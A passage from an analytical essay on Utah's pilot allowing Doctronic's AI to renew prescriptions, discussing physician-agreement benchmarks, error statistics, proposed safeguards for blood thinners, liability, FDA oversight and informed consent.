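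The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. They could notice that it had drawn the wrong conclusion from a patient's answers, but, as with the fluid chart, they were much less likely to notice a kidney problem that it never asked about. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which would be more informative if its reviewers could also see the patients' full records.

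The state also has to decide how much agreement is enough. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists how often its system matches physicians as a benchmark but gives no figure. The Utah Department of Commerce does set figures for a second pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs. It requires more than 98 per cent agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000. Doctronic's system would miss the first threshold at either 91 or 97 per cent, though the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

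Even perfect agreement over 250 patients would be weak evidence against rare mistakes. If the system makes a certain dangerous error once in every 1,000 patients, the chance that it makes none in the first 250 is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. For the first 1,250, the chance is still about 29 per cent. Only some of these patients take blood thinners, so there will be even less evidence about those drugs.

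In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed stricter rules for these drugs. Before each refill, the system would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke caused by bleeding, other drugs that interact, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the patient to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and another review every six months. The proposal is a large improvement, but its laboratory requirement casts doubt on the state's claim that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

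In the same memorandum, the state reasonably argues against demanding too much. Many ordinary renewals involve little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can already give a short emergency supply from dispensing records alone. A patient who can't renew a blood thinner may go without it and have a stroke. But the state also concedes that a patient's full record matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic does.

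#### Who is liable

A physician who signs a prescription is normally responsible if it was a mistake, but the agreement largely removes the risk of professional discipline. Utah's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, or against a physician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no contact with the patient. In the third phase, a physician's name could therefore appear on a prescription she has never seen. The pharmacist would know from the signature whom to call, but the physician would not have accepted responsibility for the decision in any informed way.

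Under the agreement, injured patients keep all their legal remedies, including the right to sue, and Doctronic has promised to cover any claims against the state agencies. But the state found a statement in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a limit on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In a May memorandum, the state proposed deleting the statement and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. Its slides include updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

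In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a physician who signs. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but she must first show that the renewal was negligent. Her best evidence would be a log of the system's questions, her answers and the guideline it applied.

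It is not clear that federal law fills the gap. Under FDA guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which states regulate. Its executives, interviewed for ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. In the third phase, no professional will review the basis of most decisions, and the FDA has not validated the system in place of that review, so the pilot itself has to validate it. The pilot is already a model for others. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah's pilots also included the companies Nolla and August AI, and that two large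 health systems had signed on.

### What the patient agrees to

Since *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), many American courts have required physicians to disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider important in deciding on a treatment. Consenting to a drug's risks is different from consenting to let a machine decide whether to renew the prescription. Someone who has taken apixaban for years may understand the risk of bleeding but not know how a renewal system might fail.

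Before the Doctronic system discusses a prescription, it must tell the patient the company's name, that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain, and she must acknowledge this. The company has also promised to notify patients about the programme, obtain their consent and offer a human physician throughout. These protections are useful, but the required disclosures leave out three things a reasonable patient could well want to know: how often physicians disagree with the system, whether a physician will see her request, and which parts of her medical history the system can't access.

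She may also find it hard to get reasons later. Utah's telehealth rules normally require a provider to keep a patient's medical records and make them available to her, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from this. The company must log the AI's decisions for review, but nothing in the agreement clearly entitles her to read the log. If she bleeds after a renewal, she may need a lawyer to find out what information the system had about her.

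The patient cannot sensibly consent to each hold at 20:00, because she may be asleep or in pain and the agent may have to act before anyone can ask her. The staff can tell her on admission that software may delay some of her drugs, that a nurse can overrule it, and that she can ask them to check with a physician first. In the morning they owe her a plain explanation. They might say that a blood test suggested bleeding, that she missed one dose, that her risk of a clot is a little higher for now, and that a second test will settle whether to restart the drug.

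Consent to automation also includes the freedom to decline a safeguard. In its May memorandum, the state recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records or have a free appointment with a clinician, and ask for a reason if they refuse both. Requiring one or the other would shut out some people who have no regular physician. But the right dose of apixaban depends partly on kidney function, and the pharmacy database does not contain kidney tests. If a patient refuses because she sees no need to share her records, her refusal is informed only if somebody has told her both of these facts.
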